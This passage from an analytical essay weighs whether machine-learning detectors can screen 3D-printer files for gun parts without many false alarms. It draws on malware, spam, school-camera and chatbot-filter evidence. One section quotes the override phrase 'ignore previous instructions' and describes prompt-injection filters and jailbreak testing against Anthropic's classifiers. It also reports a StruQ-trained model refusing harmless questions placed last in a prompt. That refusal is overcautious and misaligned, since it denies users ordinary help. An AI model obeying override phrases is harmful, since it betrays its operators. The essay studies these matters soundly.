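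The compression example gives a rough idea of how many matched negatives a developer might need. Suppose she has 4,000 banned files and 4,000 harmless ones, and mesh density is a shortcut that takes 200 bits to describe. If 100 of the harmless files are hobbyists' parts with the same mesh density as the banned ones, the shortcut's total description length is about 880 bits, still far less than the defining rule's 2,000. With 400 such files, the total is about 2,130 bits, and the defining rule is slightly shorter. As with the banned designs, copies are a poor substitute for different designs. If the 400 files were copies of only four brackets, a classifier could memorise all four and keep the shortcut for a total of 1,400 bits.

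Removing a shortcut from the training data can work well. Arp and colleagues studied software that identifies programmers by their coding style, using entries to a programming contest. Many contestants pasted the same personal block of code into every entry, whether they needed it or not. When the researchers deleted the unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. When they also deleted it from the training files and retrained the systems, accuracy was only 6% or 7% below the original, because the systems had learned other features that identified the programmers. But developers can't assume that the next feature a system learns will be the right one, since Mohammed and Zhang's network learned to use the certificate instead.

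### What matching costs

Someone with expert knowledge of guns has to decide which features of a part are defining and check that each edited copy no longer works. A mistake puts a working gun part among the harmless examples. The work also requires access to the banned files. Geometry and the City Lab avoided copying its devices onto a shared server, and says that no shared collection with proper safeguards exists. A company that sells cheap printers may find it hard to do this work itself.

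Matching can also go wrong without anyone noticing. None of the nine packers that Aghakhani and colleagues used worked on every program. One of them, PECompact, packed 84% of the malware but only 33% of the harmless programs. The packed samples therefore included different fractions of the two groups, which could create a new difference between them. A re-meshing program that often fails on rough household scans but rarely on CAD parts could do the same to a collection of printable files.

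Matched negatives can't replace ordinary ones either. In a separate experiment, as Aghakhani and colleagues replaced unpacked harmless programs with packed ones, false positives on unpacked programs rose from 3.18% to 16.24%. A detector trained only on gun parts and close imitations might likewise wrongly flag vases. The developer needs both kinds of negatives and must cover new sources as they appear. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) notes that classifiers can sort packed programs provided the packers aren't too novel. When Aghakhani and colleagues left one packer out of training at a time, the false-positive rate on that packer's programs stayed below 18% for six of the nine packers but reached 44%, 47% and 83% for the others.

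### When the file doesn't show the difference

Matching works only if something is left to learn once the incidental features are gone. Aghakhani and colleagues tested the extreme case by writing a packer that encrypts the entire program. Its output reveals nothing about what the program does until someone runs it, yet a classifier reached 72.67% accuracy. The harmless programs in the collection tended to be larger, and after encryption this difference still showed in the size of the files and the apparent randomness of their contents. Without those two features, accuracy fell to 56.85%. The rest of the advantage came from an imbalance in how the researchers had selected the other features. When they corrected that too, accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

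If a file doesn't contain the defining feature, a classifier that seems to work must be using something else. The classifier had learned nothing about malice, but a developer who stopped at 72.67% might have concluded that the method was promising and needed more data.

Weinberg's gun-safety switch and door switch may be a similar case, in which the door switch is already a perfect matched negative. If so, the developer would have to block both switches, allow both, or get information from outside the file.

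Antivirus software can get that information by running the program. *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes detecting packed programs as a way to choose which ones to unpack and observe, which is computationally intensive. Packing is then a reason to look further, and flagging a harmless packed program uses some of the company's computing time. A printer can't run a door switch to see what it does, so a closer look would probably mean asking the user or sending the file to a human reviewer.

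## False positives and how often they would occur

Premise 3 is that a detector relying on an incidental feature will block harmless objects that share it. Retraining could fix these errors, for example by adding hooks that have the invented collection's chamfer to the harmless examples. Retraining may not help at all when a harmless part has the same shape as a gun part, as with Weinberg's two switches.

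### Harmless parts with the same shape

Many gun parts do the same jobs as parts of other machines. Weinberg notes that engineering software can calculate where a spring will come under stress over its lifetime but can't determine whether the spring belongs to a door, a shock absorber or a catapult. A trade press article, 3D Printing Industry's *3D Printer Gun Screening Laws Tested by Technical and Enforcement Doubts*, says a gun component might also resemble a door hinge or tool housing. Weinberg argues from his experience at a printing service and doesn't estimate how many gun parts have harmless lookalikes.

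If two files contain exactly the same shape, a detector that uses only shape has to give them the same score. The best score it can give, according to the formula in the previous section, is the banned share of all files with that shape. Suppose people print a certain switch 1,000 times, and ten of those switches are for guns. The best score is 0.01 for all 1,000 files. A threshold below 0.01 blocks the ten gun switches along with 990 harmless ones, and any higher threshold allows all 1,000. A larger training set or a better network can't change this.

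Training can make false positives more common. A classifier trained on 50 gun switches and 50 door switches will score every such switch at 0.5, because half of the switches in its training set are banned, even though only one in a hundred is banned in the real mixture.

Most lookalikes won't be identical to the banned part. A safety switch has to fit a particular gun, and a door switch might have a pin slightly too wide to fit. A detector that measured the pin precisely could tell the two apart, but it would miss gun switches made with slightly different dimensions. For near-lookalikes, then, measuring more closely reduces false positives but increases misses, and the developer can choose the balance. For exact lookalikes, the other parts in the same print job might indicate what the switch is for.

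Legislators also affect how many lookalikes there are. New York's broader ban probably takes in more parts that resemble ordinary hardware than California's does.

### Filters that react to the word "ignore"

The best measurements of the other cause, a shared incidental feature, come from software that screens text. In a prompt injection, an attacker tries to override the instructions of a chatbot or other AI system, often with a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions". Companies use small classifiers to block such text before it reaches the AI system. But people also use the word "ignore" in harmless questions, such as whether they can ignore a warning in their code.

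Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure how often these classifiers block harmless text that contains typical attack words. They picked out words that ranked much higher by frequency in a collection of attacks than in a collection of ordinary prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise narrowed the list to 113 trigger words. The language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 with one of the words, 113 with two and 113 with three, and the researchers checked them all by hand.

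The table shows how often each system wrongly flagged harmless text and what share of real attacks it caught. The first five systems are existing prompt filters, and the next two are language models that the researchers instructed to do the same job. InjecGuard is the researchers' own filter.

| System | Ordinary text flagged (%) | NotInject flagged (%) | Attacks caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8 | 43.4 | 48.6 |
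| LakeraGuard | 9.1 | 12.4 | 53.2 |
| Fmops | 65.4 | 94.4 | 93.5 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 94.7 | 91.5 |
| PromptGuard | 73.2 | 99.1 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 13.3 | 79.1 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 28.3 |
| InjecGuard | 14.3 | 12.7 | 77.4 |

The effect of trigger words is clearest in ProtectAIv2, which was three times as likely to flag a harmless prompt from NotInject as an ordinary one. Fmops, Deepset and PromptGuard flagged nearly everything in NotInject, but they also flagged about two-thirds or more of ordinary text, so trigger words can't be their only problem. LakeraGuard, a commercial product, did only slightly worse on NotInject than on ordinary text.

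Every prompt in NotInject is harmless, so a filter that never flagged anything would get a perfect score. Li and Liu's comparison of these results with random guessing, which would flag half of the prompts, therefore means little. LlamaGuard3 came close to a perfect score but missed most of the attacks.

ProtectAIv2 flagged 24% of the sentences with one trigger word, 52% of those with two and 54% of those with three. The words themselves may have raised the scores, but so might the subject matter, since sentences with more trigger words were also more often about technical subjects. To separate the two effects, a researcher has to remove the trigger words and leave the rest of the text unchanged.

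*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 113 harmless prompts that each contained three trigger words.

| Filter | Flagged with trigger words (%) | Flagged without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| FMOPS | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 87.6 | 86.7 |

Removing the trigger words eliminated more than half of the false positives for ProtectAIv2 and PromptGuard 2, which is strong evidence of a shortcut. For the other three detectors, most of the false positives remained. LakeraGuard flagged these prompts about 49 percentage points more often than ordinary text, and removing the trigger words narrowed that gap by only 11 points. Something else about the sentences, perhaps their subject or the style of the language model that wrote them, must account for the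 rest. A developer who saw only the 49-point gap would overestimate how many of the errors the trigger words caused.

The two papers also disagree about LakeraGuard. Li and Liu found that it flagged about 20% of the prompts with three trigger words, while the other paper reported 58.5%. The company may have changed its product between the tests, or the researchers may have run it differently.

A shortcut can be a position in the prompt as well as a word. Li, Yu and colleagues also tested language models that developers had trained to resist injected instructions, which often came late in the prompt in the training data. A Llama 3 model trained with a method called StruQ had apparently learned to treat whatever comes last as an attack. When the researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt, it refused the first 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Without that training,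 the rates were 0.5% and 4%.

### How far retraining helps

To train InjecGuard, Li and Liu began with about 76,000 prompts from public collections. These contained few attacks in formats such as emails and spreadsheets, so they had a language model write 435 more of them. This is the same idea as making altered copies of banned designs. The new filter caught more attacks and flagged less ordinary text, but it did worse on NotInject.

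| Training data | Ordinary text flagged (%) | NotInject flagged (%) | Attacks caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collections | 21.5 | 24.8 | 70.2 |
| With 435 more attacks | 18.6 | 35.7 | 76.0 |
| With 435 more attacks and 1,000 harmless sentences | 14.3 | 12.7 | 77.4 |

The last row shows the effect of the researchers' remedy. They fed the filter every word and word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so any word the filter flagged was one it had learned to associate with attacks. A language model then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences around those words, and the researchers retrained the filter from scratch with them included. False positives on NotInject fell by almost two-thirds, and the filter caught slightly more attacks than before.

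Adding more such sentences reduces false positives further, but the filter then misses more attacks. With 2,000 sentences, it flagged only 7.4% of NotInject but caught only 71.1% of the attacks. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average score. The published version, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), renames the filter and reports an advantage of 30.4% over the best existing model.

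This is good evidence that better training can stop a detector relying on a shortcut, but the test favoured the new training because the same language model, given the same instructions, wrote both the new training sentences and NotInject. On a separate collection of difficult harmless prompts, the new training reduced false positives only from 12.1% to 8.9%.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained filters, the best of which flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts in ordinary held-out data. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.988 out of 1. They then collected 872 harmless prompts about security, instructions to AI systems or related subjects from three public collections, without using any filter to choose them. The same filter flagged 31.4% of these prompts.

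A stricter threshold didn't solve the problem. In one training run, about a third of the harmless prompts in the full set of difficult examples scored 0.9 or higher, which put them among the attacks. When Shire and Kim tried every threshold and required an F1 score of at least 0.95, the filter still flagged an average of 22.6% of the prompts from public collections. Mislabelled attacks can't explain much of this, because two people independently judged whether 200 of the difficult examples were harmless and disagreed about only one.

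Shire and Kim then retrained their filters with extra harmless prompts that resembled attacks, much as Li and Liu had done. False positives nearly disappeared on test prompts written in the same style as the additions. On prompts from public collections, they stayed far above the researchers' 10% target, even when the researchers added more of the extra prompts. Retraining might have reduced these too if the extra prompts had matched the public collections, but Shire and Kim didn't test that. Their results show that retraining can remove the false positives a developer anticipates and still leave many others.

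Some false positives come from text that nobody would find suspicious. Two of Shire and Kim's filters flagged about a quarter of harmless passages from European human rights cases, although one filter's results varied a lot between training runs. Both flagged almost none of the harmless medical text.

If the developer of a gun-part detector draws the matched negatives herself, they may prevent false positives only on parts that resemble her drawings. She would also need a broad sample of the files people actually print, which a printer company could collect more easily than a university.

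Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) had more success. In *CAPTURE*, they report that training a filter on examples set in a realistic context greatly reduced both false positives and missed attacks on their own test sets, and that the filter also did well on tests from elsewhere. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a classifier to estimate how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each account for every word of a text. It then chooses the label that does better. Because it has to account for the whole text, it gains less from a single telling phrase, and they report that it flags fewer harmless prompts that merely look unsafe.

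### A crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, armed police handcuffed and searched Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Software that checks the school's security camera images for guns had flagged his bag of Doritos as one. The district uses this software, made by Omnilert, on more than 7,000 cameras. It sends alerts to people who decide what to do.

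According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert came at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23. Tsui and Sottile report in CNN's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that the principal hadn't immediately realised that the staff had cancelled the alert.

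The software produced the false positive, but people's responses to it led to an armed search. Omnilert told CNN that the process had "functioned as intended", meaning that the software had passed a possible threat to people for a quick check. A company reviewer judged that the image showed a gun, and the district's staff later decided that it didn't.

Omnilert told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it had caused the mistake, and that most people would still see a gun in the image. Allen, who said the police had shown him the image, disagreed. He told a local television station that he had been holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out". Omnilert wouldn't release the image, citing its privacy policy.

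None of these accounts establishes why the model made the error. The bag may have looked like a gun from that angle, and a single camera image may not have contained enough information to tell the two apart. The model could also have learned to associate guns with something incidental, such as a certain position of the hands. Omnilert's explanation is consistent with either cause, and the company offered no test to distinguish them.

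The case also shows why false-positive counts from different places are hard to compare. The security director of Charles County's schools, also in Maryland, told the Banner that his district had used Omnilert since 2023 without a false positive. He also described contacting parents after the system flagged students who turned out to have been playing with toy weapons. He apparently doesn't count a toy gun as a false positive, but it would be one under a law that bans only working guns.

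### What a test with no false alarms shows

The Columbia benchmark's geometric signature produced no false positives on 1,000 harmless shapes. The true false-positive rate could be zero, but it could also be high enough to cause trouble for a printer company.

If the true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent harmless files produce no false alarms is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *n* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.3%, that chance is about 5%, and any higher rate would make it smaller. A test of 1,000 harmless files with no false alarms therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.3%, or 3,000 per million. For *n* files, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

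To show with 95% confidence that a detector meets Geometry and the City Lab's target of at most 1 false alarm in 10,000 harmless files, the lab would have to test about 30,000 such files without a false alarm. This is because, when no false alarms occur, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about 3 divided by the number of files tested. If any occurred, the lab would have to test more files.

| False alarms in the test | Highest plausible rate after 1,000 files | Files needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
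|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 0.47% | 47,000 |
| 2 | 0.63% | 63,000 |

A detector that only just meets the target, with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, would have a 95% chance of failing the 30,000-file test by raising at least one false alarm. A detector with a tenth of that rate would still fail about a quarter of the time. The lab proposes using datasets 10 to 100 times larger. Ten times as many harmless test files would be too few to show that a detector meets the target, even if it raised no false alarms, while a hundred times as many would allow up to four.

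These figures assume that the files are independent. The benchmark's harmless shapes seem to include altered copies, and a detector that clears one copy of a mug will probably clear the others. If the 1,000 shapes came from 200 objects, and the detector gave the same verdict on every copy of an object, the test would amount to 200 independent trials, and the limit would be 1.5%, not 0.3%. The lab doesn't report how many distinct objects it used.

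The limit also applies only to files like those in the test, because the calculation treats the 1,000 shapes as a random sample of household scans and CAD parts of the sort the lab collected. Suppose 1% of the files people print are small hardware parts resembling gun parts, and the detector blocks a fifth of them and no other harmless files. Its false-positive rate in use would be 0.2%, or 2,000 per million, which is 20 times the lab's target. A test set without such parts would produce no false alarms, however large it was.

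Shire and Kim's filter flagged about 1.2% of the harmless prompts in its held-out set, but nearly a third of the harmless prompts about security. A statistician given only the held-out results would conclude, with high confidence, that the filter flags between 1% and 2% of harmless prompts. That range holds for prompts like the held-out ones, but not for prompts about security. A larger held-out set of the same kind would have narrowed the range without revealing the higher rate.

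The 0.3% limit applies only to the geometric signature. The lab hasn't published false-alarm counts for its two neural networks, the detectors that premise 3 is about.

### When almost every file is harmless

Even a very low false-positive rate can produce more wrong blocks than correct ones, because nearly all files are harmless. Rare events can also make accuracy misleading. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes a public collection of attacks on an email assistant in which fewer than 1% of the attempts succeeded completely. A classifier that labelled every attempt a failure would be more than 99% accurate but would miss every attack that fully succeeded.

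Suppose people send 10 million files to their printers, and 100 of those files are banned. This base rate of 1 in 100,000 is assumed for this example. Suppose also that the detector catches 99.9% of banned files and wrongly blocks 1 in 10,000 harmless ones. These rates meet both of the Columbia lab's targets.

- Banned files blocked: 100 × 0.999 ≈ 100
- Harmless files blocked: 9,999,900 × 0.0001 ≈ 1,000
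- Share of blocks that are correct: 100 / 1,100 ≈ 9%

About ten of every eleven blocked files would be harmless. Catching more banned files would barely lower this share, since the detector already catches nearly all of them. The share depends on the false-positive rate and the base rate, and the next table shows it for different values of both.

| False-positive rate | Harmless files blocked | Correct blocks if 100 files are banned | Correct blocks if 1,000 are banned | Correct blocks if 10,000 are banned |
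|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 30,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 25% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

The top row uses the highest false positive rate that the clean 1,000-file test leaves plausible. With 100 banned files, only about one block in 300 would be correct, though the actual false positive rate could be far lower. The base rate of banned files matters just as much, and it could differ greatly between a library's printer and a website where people share gun designs. It could also fall after a law takes effect, if people stop sending banned files to printers that check them. A smaller share of the detector's blocks would then be correct, even if the detector had not become any worse.

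A school camera system has a similar problem on a larger scale. If each of 7,000 cameras supplied one image per second for ten hours, the software would examine about 250 million images a day. A false-positive rate of 1 in 100 million would still mean two or three false alarms daily. (The image rate is again an assumption, and because successive images are nearly identical, real alarms would tend to come in bursts.)

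The detector in the example is useful even though only 9% of its blocks are correct. It has reduced 10 million files to 1,100 and raised the proportion of banned ones from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 11. At two minutes per file, about as long as the staff in Baltimore County took to cancel the alert, a person could review all 1,100 in 37 hours. A gun part may take longer to judge than a crisp packet, however, and a reviewer who sees only the shape of a door switch has no more information than the detector had.

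What the detector does after flagging a file therefore matters as much as how often it is wrong. A refusal that the user can appeal wastes some of their time, while an automatic report to the police could end as badly as the alert at Kenwood. Supporters say that imperfect screening still adds useful friction, a view that 3D Printing Industry also reports, but they have to count the friction for harmless users too. In the example, the law would stop 100 gun files and wrongly refuse 1,000 other prints.

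At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, wrong refusals would be a small burden for most printer owners. Someone who prints 200 different files a year would have about a 2% chance of at least one wrong refusal in that year. At a rate of 0.3%, the chance would be 45%.

False positives would affect some designs and people more than others. If the detector wrongly blocks a popular phone stand, it blocks every attempt to print it, so a single error on a design with 50,000 downloads could outweigh thousands of correct decisions about obscure ones. A test that counts each design once would not show this. Errors caused by resemblance would also fall mostly on people who make parts that resemble gun parts. A small company that prints replacement door hardware could have many of its jobs refused by a detector that most hobbyists never notice.

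## Evasion and retraining

Premise 4 is that people who want to print banned designs will remove whatever feature the detector relies on, which forces the developers to retrain it, and the cycle repeats. The same thing happened earlier with email spam. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) recount that simple spam filters worked well until spammers learned to fool them, and that spammers found new tricks each time developers caught up. Dalvi and colleagues described the contest as a game between a classifier and an evader, and calculated each side's best move.

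### The cheapest change that works

The evader starts with an item that the classifier would block. Getting it past the classifier is worth a fixed amount, but changing a feature involves a loss, which may be of money, time or usefulness. The evader looks for the set of changes that brings the score below the threshold with the smallest total loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the value of success. A spammer, for example, won't rewrite an email so heavily that it no longer helps to sell the product.

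Dalvi and colleagues worked this out for naive Bayes, a classifier that gives each feature a number of points and adds them up. The points for a feature are

ln (share of banned items that have it / share of harmless items that have it)

A feature found in every banned item and in one harmless item in a thousand adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9 points, to an item's total. If that total is 5 points above the threshold, the evader has to remove at least 5 points while impairing the part as little as possible. An incidental feature that the classifier relies on heavily is the obvious one to change, because it carries many points and the part works just as well without it.

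### Three rounds of retraining

Suppose every banned design in a developer's collection has the four features below, and getting a banned part printed is worth 20 units to an evader. All the figures are invented.

| Feature | Cost of removing it | Harmless files that have it, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Chamfer | 1 | 1,000 |
| Ribbed side | 2 | 5,000 |
| Rounded base | 4 | 30,000 |
| Working geometry | More than 20 | 100 |

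At first, the classifier relies on the chamfer, the easiest of the four features to extract. It blocks all the banned files and 1,000 of every million harmless ones. Evaders remove the chamfer at a cost of 1 unit.

The developer collects some of the altered files, copies them, labels them "banned" and retrains the classifier. The chamfer no longer picks out every banned file, so the classifier switches to the next easy feature, the ribs, and blocks 5,000 harmless files per million. Removing the ribs takes the evaders another 2 units. After the next retraining, the classifier relies on the rounded base and blocks 30,000 harmless files per million (3%), 30 times as many as at the start. The evaders have used only 3 units so far and can get past the detector again with 4 more.

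False positives rise in this example because each new feature is more common among harmless files than the one before. This could easily happen, but it isn't certain, because a network learns the features that are easiest to extract, and the next easiest might be rarer among harmless files. The classifier might also keep its old rule and memorise each altered version as an exception, as in the compression example. False positives would then grow very little, but the next altered version would also evade detection.

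One more retraining could end the evasion. By then, the evaders have removed each of the three incidental features from some banned files, which gives the developer the varied examples that the original collection lacked. Only the working geometry is common to all the banned files. If the classifier learns it, false positives fall to 100 per million, and the evaders stop because success is not worth what it would take to change the geometry.

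The developer has to obtain those examples, though. People who receive spam can report it, but someone whose printer fails to block a banned part is unlikely to report it. The developer would depend on files that evaders share publicly and on guns that police seize, which New York's law allows the state to scan. There could be a lot to collect. *Blocking the Blueprint* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2024) cites a study that found more than 2,100 plans for printed guns between 2021 and 2023, or about two a day if that period covers three full years. It also notes that many designs are slight modifications of existing ones.

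### Spam filters that adapted without more false alarms

Dalvi and colleagues' experiments give some evidence that adapting to evaders does not necessarily raise false positives. The experiments used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones. When a simulated spammer could make up to 20 small changes to each message, all 481 got through.

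The researchers then built a filter that checked whether a message might be spam disguised with little effort. It missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. Under different rules about what the spammer could change, the new filter missed 164 spam messages, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter, and false positives fell from two to one.

The new filter had a large advantage because it was built with exact knowledge of the spammer's costs and strategy. It also benefited from the spammer's thoroughness, because if spammers alter every message, one that looks like unaltered spam is probably legitimate and the filter can safely let it through. A printer company couldn't relax its detector in this way, because casual users would keep downloading the original gun files.

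When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Features that helped the spammer in one round became evidence of spam in the next. The spammer then dropped them, and they became evidence of legitimate mail again. In each round, the researchers fitted the filter's underlying model to only the latest messages. A developer who keeps every earlier version in the training set might avoid this cycle, but the classifier would then have to fit an increasingly varied set of banned files.

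Dalvi and colleagues prove that a simple version of the game always has a stable outcome, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. In that version, some changes may be impossible for the evader, and the rest are equally hard. In practice, too, whether a contest ends probably depends on what the evader can't change.

### Features that an evader has to keep

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) studied detectors for PDF documents that carry harmful code. They call a feature conserved if changing it on its own would stop a malicious file from working. They found eight conserved features among the 6,087 structural features that one detector, SL2013, checks for, and seven among the 961 used by its successor, Hidost.

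Ordinary training doesn't single out conserved features. When the researchers used a standard statistical method to choose eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved, and the resulting classifier was easy to evade. Some features, such as whether a document names its author, correlate closely with malware only because attackers are lazy.

Tong and colleagues tested the detectors with EvadeML, a program that automatically alters malicious PDFs and checks that they still do harm. They retrained the detectors against it in several ways. The table gives the percentage of 100 malicious files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

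| Retraining | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 2 |
| On files that EvadeML had altered | 96 | 98 |
| On simulated changes to any feature | 62 | 70 |
| On simulated changes to all but the conserved features | 87 | 100 |

The second row comes from running the commenter's contest. The researchers attacked SL2013, added the files that evaded detection to its training set, retrained it and attacked again. The first few rounds achieved little. After ten rounds, EvadeML could no longer disguise any of the 40 files, and the detector was still about as accurate on ordinary files. Retraining can therefore make a detector resistant to one particular attacker.

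It didn't protect the detectors from a different opponent. A second automated attack, MalGAN, got every file past most of the detectors that had learned from EvadeML. The detectors in the last row caught everything it produced. (MalGAN altered only the lists of features that describe each file, so nobody checked that the results would work as real malware.)

Relying on conserved features alone is a poor solution. A version of SL2013 that used only its eight conserved features stopped EvadeML completely, but when the researchers set its threshold to flag 4% of harmless documents, it still missed 11% of ordinary malware. Conserved features, which an evader can't remove, can also appear in harmless files. Many harmless documents contain embedded scripts, for example, and a door switch may have the same working shape as a gun's safety switch.

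Tong and colleagues did better by keeping all the features and training the classifier on the assumption that evaders could change any except the conserved ones. The AUC for SL2013 stayed above 99.9%, although the detector caught slightly fewer malicious files at the extremely low false-positive rates that a printer company would need.

An evader may also be able to hide a conserved feature without removing it. Tong and colleagues designed one attack around a flaw in how a third detector read files. Every altered file got past a version of the detector that used only conserved features, but the version that used all the features stopped 98% of them. The researchers conclude that conserved features may be only part of the solution.

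### When a machine part has conserved features

A part that has to fit a factory-made product must keep certain dimensions, just as the cuts on a door key must match the lock. The conversion devices in the Columbia benchmark, for example, have to fit a particular pistol. A designer who controls both sides of a joint has more freedom to choose its dimensions. Detection may therefore be more reliable for parts that attach to existing products than for complete designs.

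Dimensions vary by degree, whereas a PDF either contains a script or doesn't. A key still turns if its cuts are very slightly too deep, so a detector has to block a range of depths. Tong and colleagues defined conserved features only for properties that a file either has or lacks, and they warn that useful conserved features may be inherently harder to find among measurements.

Checking several dimensions together can keep false positives low even if the detector must accept a wide range on each. Suppose that, on any one dimension, 5% of small harmless parts fall within the range that would work in a banned part, and that the dimensions vary independently. Checking two dimensions would then flag 2,500 harmless parts per million, checking three would flag 125, and checking four would flag about six. The Columbia lab's target is fewer than 100 per million, so three dimensions would narrowly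 miss it and four would easily meet it. The false positive rate for real parts would be higher, because designers build around standard screws, pins and springs, so the same combinations of sizes recur.

The detector also has to measure the constrained dimensions. Size may be one of the most useful conserved features of a part that has to fit something else, but PointNet and the vibration signature both discard it.

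Finding out which features are conserved is harder for a machine part than for a PDF. Tong and colleagues could open an altered PDF on an isolated computer and see whether it still did harm. Checking whether an altered gun part still works requires analysing the mechanism or printing and testing the part, which is slow and may be illegal for a printer company.

### Generated examples in chatbot filters

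Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, has built filters in much the way the forum commenter objected to. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters for requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a list of forbidden and permitted subjects, which they call a constitution, and had a language model generate harmful and harmless text to match it. They then made altered versions of the text, for instance by translating or paraphrasing it.

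A prototype refused about 44% of Claude's traffic, which made it unusable. For the next version, the researchers greatly extended the list of permitted subjects, adjusted the thresholds and used more kinds of alteration. Refusals fell to about 1.74%, and a replayed sample of earlier attacks succeeded less often than against the prototype. Better training had reduced both kinds of error, unlike in the three-round example. But the attackers had targeted the prototype and had not yet had a chance to adapt to its replacement.

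Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. With this version in place, Claude refused more than 95% of attacks that used kinds of alteration absent from the classifiers' training, compared with 14% without classifiers. The image networks in earlier experiments did far worse on unfamiliar noise. One likely reason is that Anthropic's classifiers started out as large language models, which could already recognize many ways of saying the same thing, while a network trained only on a few dozen gun parts has no earlier training on shapes to draw on.

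Attackers still found ways past these filters, and Anthropic redesigned them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that the new system flagged 0.05% of requests in a month of Claude's traffic. Even if all of them were harmless, the false-positive rate was no higher than 0.05%.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents this refusal rate as an 87% drop from the earlier 0.38%, but the two figures come from different models, rules and traffic samples. Cunningham and colleagues also report a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older design. Compared with that version, refusals fell by about a third.

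| System | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Share of traffic refused | About 44% |
| 2025 improved version | Share of traffic refused | About 1.74% |
| 2025 version for chemical weapons | Increase in refusals | 0.38 points |
| Older design, as measured in 2026 | Share of traffic refused | 0.073% |
| 2026 system | Share of traffic flagged | 0.05% |

The new system is also probably harder to evade, though the difference could be due to chance. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design and one weakness in 198,000 attempts on the new one. If the two were equally strong, testers would have found between three and four weaknesses in the new system on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

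Evading the filters can make the chatbot less useful to an attacker. Anthropic reports that some successful strategies cut the model's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to as low as 32%. Others reduced the score less, and the company expects that attackers could find strategies that reduce it even less.

Part of the new design might suit printers. A first check that takes little compute examines all the traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a slower, more accurate classifier, which the system consults before refusing anything. A printer could run a simple check itself and upload only doubtful files. If the proportions were similar, about 94% of designs would never leave the owner's machine, which would answer much of the EFF's objection to sending every file to a server.

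Errors still affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. A gun-part detector could likewise flag makers of door hardware more often than other users. Anthropic runs its classifiers on its own systems, so it can update them for every user at once. A printer company can't do this, because many printers have no internet connection and would run an old detector until their owners updated it.

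### Updating the screening of DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA check orders against known dangerous sequences. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether screening programs could recognise AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern. Some programs couldn't do so reliably. After their developers updated them, the programs detected an average of 97% of the versions that computer analysis had rated more likely to keep their function.

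This is a good example of defenders retraining before a known attack forces them to. Counting the versions most likely to work is also the right approach, since a version that doesn't work is useless to an evader. But the analysis predicted function without testing it in a laboratory, and a detection rate doesn't show how many legitimate orders the updated software flags.

*Beyond sequence similarity* argues that screening should eventually look for dangerous functions whether or not a sequence resembles a known one. Physics and chemistry tightly limit which of the vast number of possible protein sequences work, and a model could learn those limits, which are something like conserved features. The paper proposes starting with toxins, the most manageable case. The Columbia lab reached a similar conclusion about new conversion devices. This remains a research goal in both fields.

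### Whether extra effort is enough

Supporters of blocking can concede most of premise 4 and still defend the laws, because many people will give up long before an expert would. Veilleux-Lepage makes this case while accepting that no technical measure is a complete answer and that people who design printed guns adapt quickly. 3D printing has made it much easier to produce a gun at home, and he argues that blocking would restore some of the difficulty. Other methods still take more skill, so someone whose printer blocks a job can't easily switch to one of them.

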